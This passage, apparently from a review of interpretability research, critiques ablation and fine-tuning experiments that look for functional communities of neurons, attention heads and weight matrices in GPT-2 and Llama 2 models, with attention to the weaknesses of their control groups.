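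Shilov and colleagues found a community whose removal has a similar effect. The word "fractions" has a probability of 21% after "we could conceivably give", and removing two neurons in layer 29 raises it to 74%. Almost a fifth of the communities in their table suppress a particular token. Some may respond to the context, and others may provide a nearly constant correction. Setting the neurons to their average activation instead of zero would help distinguish these cases, because it would keep the constant part.

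Zeroing neurons casts more doubt on the two necessity tests than on the sufficiency test, because an unusual internal state can easily spoil a prediction but is unlikely to produce the right one by accident. The "an" community preserves the prediction with almost 86,000 other neurons set to zero, which is strong evidence that it carries the information needed from those layers. However, a community that only adds a nearly constant correction could also pass this test if nothing else in its layers matters to the prediction.

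Wang used averages to test the 30-head community from the weight graph described earlier, which contains GPT-2 small's five main induction heads. Each test prompt has 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens. The model can predict only the second half, by looking back at the first, so the fall in its average error from the first half to the second measures its ability to copy.

Freezing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of this ability, while freezing five random groups with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%. But the five induction heads alone account for 60.8%, so freezing any community that contained them would have removed much of the ability. Freezing the other 25 heads as well, which do almost nothing individually, removed another 34 percentage points. A better control for the grouping would combine the five induction heads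 with 25 random ones from the same layers as the other 25.

Wang also tracked the model's error on ordinary text to check for more general damage. The experiment covers only one community, whose function was known in advance, so it doesn't show whether the other communities have functions of their own. But it shows that a community can include backup heads that tests of single heads would miss, and that a weight graph can be enough to find them.

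Good controls are harder to find when communities are large. In some larger models Wang tested, a community contains more than half the heads in a layer. The layer then has too few heads outside the community to form a control group of the same size, so Wang also reported controls that match only the community's total size.

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) uses this looser kind of control for groups of heads that are active together. It sets the heads in a group to zero and compares the damage with that from five random groups of the same total size. The random heads can come from any layer, so a group concentrated in layers where every head matters will look special even if the grouping is arbitrary. Also, with only five controls, an ordinary group would do more damage than all of them about one time in six.

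### Communities of whole weight matrices

Bhandari and colleagues looked for communities on a much larger scale. In their 2025 study of three Llama 2 models, a node is a whole weight matrix. Each layer has four of these in its attention part and three in its MLP part. (The paper calls them "modules", but they are parts of the architecture, and nobody has to show that they have separate functions.)

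The researchers started with 53 skills from cognitive science, such as working memory, planning and empathy, and 174 sets of multiple-choice questions. They then built the graph in four steps:

1. GPT-3.5, an older language model, labelled up to 100 questions in each set with the skills needed to answer them.
2. For each set, the researchers pruned the model by deleting the weights that seemed to matter least for those questions, and recorded what share of each matrix survived.
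3. They combined the labels with these shares to estimate how much each matrix matters for each skill.
4. They gave two matrices a strong edge if they had high values for the same skills.

In symbols, let $N_{sd}$ be the number of questions in set *d* that need skill *s*, $\Delta_d$ the change in accuracy after pruning for that set, and $r_{dk}$ the share of matrix *k* that survives. The link between the skill and the matrix, and the edge between matrices *k* and *l*, are

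$$B_{sk} = \sum_d N_{sd}\,\big(1-|\Delta_d|\big)\,r_{dk} \qquad\qquad P_{kl} = \sum_s B_{sk}\,B_{sl}$$

For example, suppose 60 questions in a set need planning, and pruning lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points and keeps 80% of a matrix. This set adds 60 × (1 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 43.2 to the link between planning and that matrix.

These edges depend on data, but they don't measure whether one matrix affects another or whether both matter for the same question. Since every term is positive or zero, a matrix that keeps most of its weights for every set of questions gets strong edges to almost everything. The researchers thinned out the graph before searching it for communities.

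They also built a graph of the skills, joining two skills if they rely on the same matrices. The communities in this graph don't match the four categories the researchers used: memory and attention, executive function, language, and social cognition. They would be expected to match if skills were organised in the model as psychologists organise them. The adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for a chance match, stayed between −0.05 and 0.08 for all three models and every amount of pruning.

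The communities of matrices differed in their skills, and the differences were statistically significant in every model. But the researchers built the edges from the matrices' skill profiles, so an algorithm that groups matrices with similar profiles should produce communities with different profiles. The result is weak evidence that the communities have different functions.

The fine-tuning experiment is more informative because it tests the communities on something that wasn't used to build the graph. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a particular task. The researchers matched each community with question sets that need its skills, then trained only the matrices in that community. They compared this with training the same number of randomly chosen matrices, training all the matrices, and not training at all.

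Training all the matrices gave the highest accuracy. The communities changed more during training than the random groups did, but training them gave no higher accuracy than training the random groups. So knowing which matrices seemed to matter for a skill didn't help the researchers choose which ones to train.

The random groups were similar to the communities, though. For each attention matrix in a community, the random group contained one of the same type from a layer or two away. Neighbouring matrices may do related work, in which case this control would hide a real advantage of the communities. Another limitation is that fine-tuning tests how well a part of the model can learn, whereas ablation tests whether the model already relies on it. A matrix could be essential for planning even if fine-tuning it does little to improve planning.

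Bhandari and colleagues conclude that skills in these models are spread widely. They may be right, but their experiment can't rule out smaller modules. A language model labelled the skills by judging what each question requires, and many questions need broad abilities such as reasoning, so the profiles may not separate the tested models' actual mechanisms. Each node is also a whole weight matrix, which is too large to show the groups of neurons that Shilov and colleagues found. The six "an" neurons, for example, would be spread over six layers, and each would be one of 14,336 neurons in its layer.
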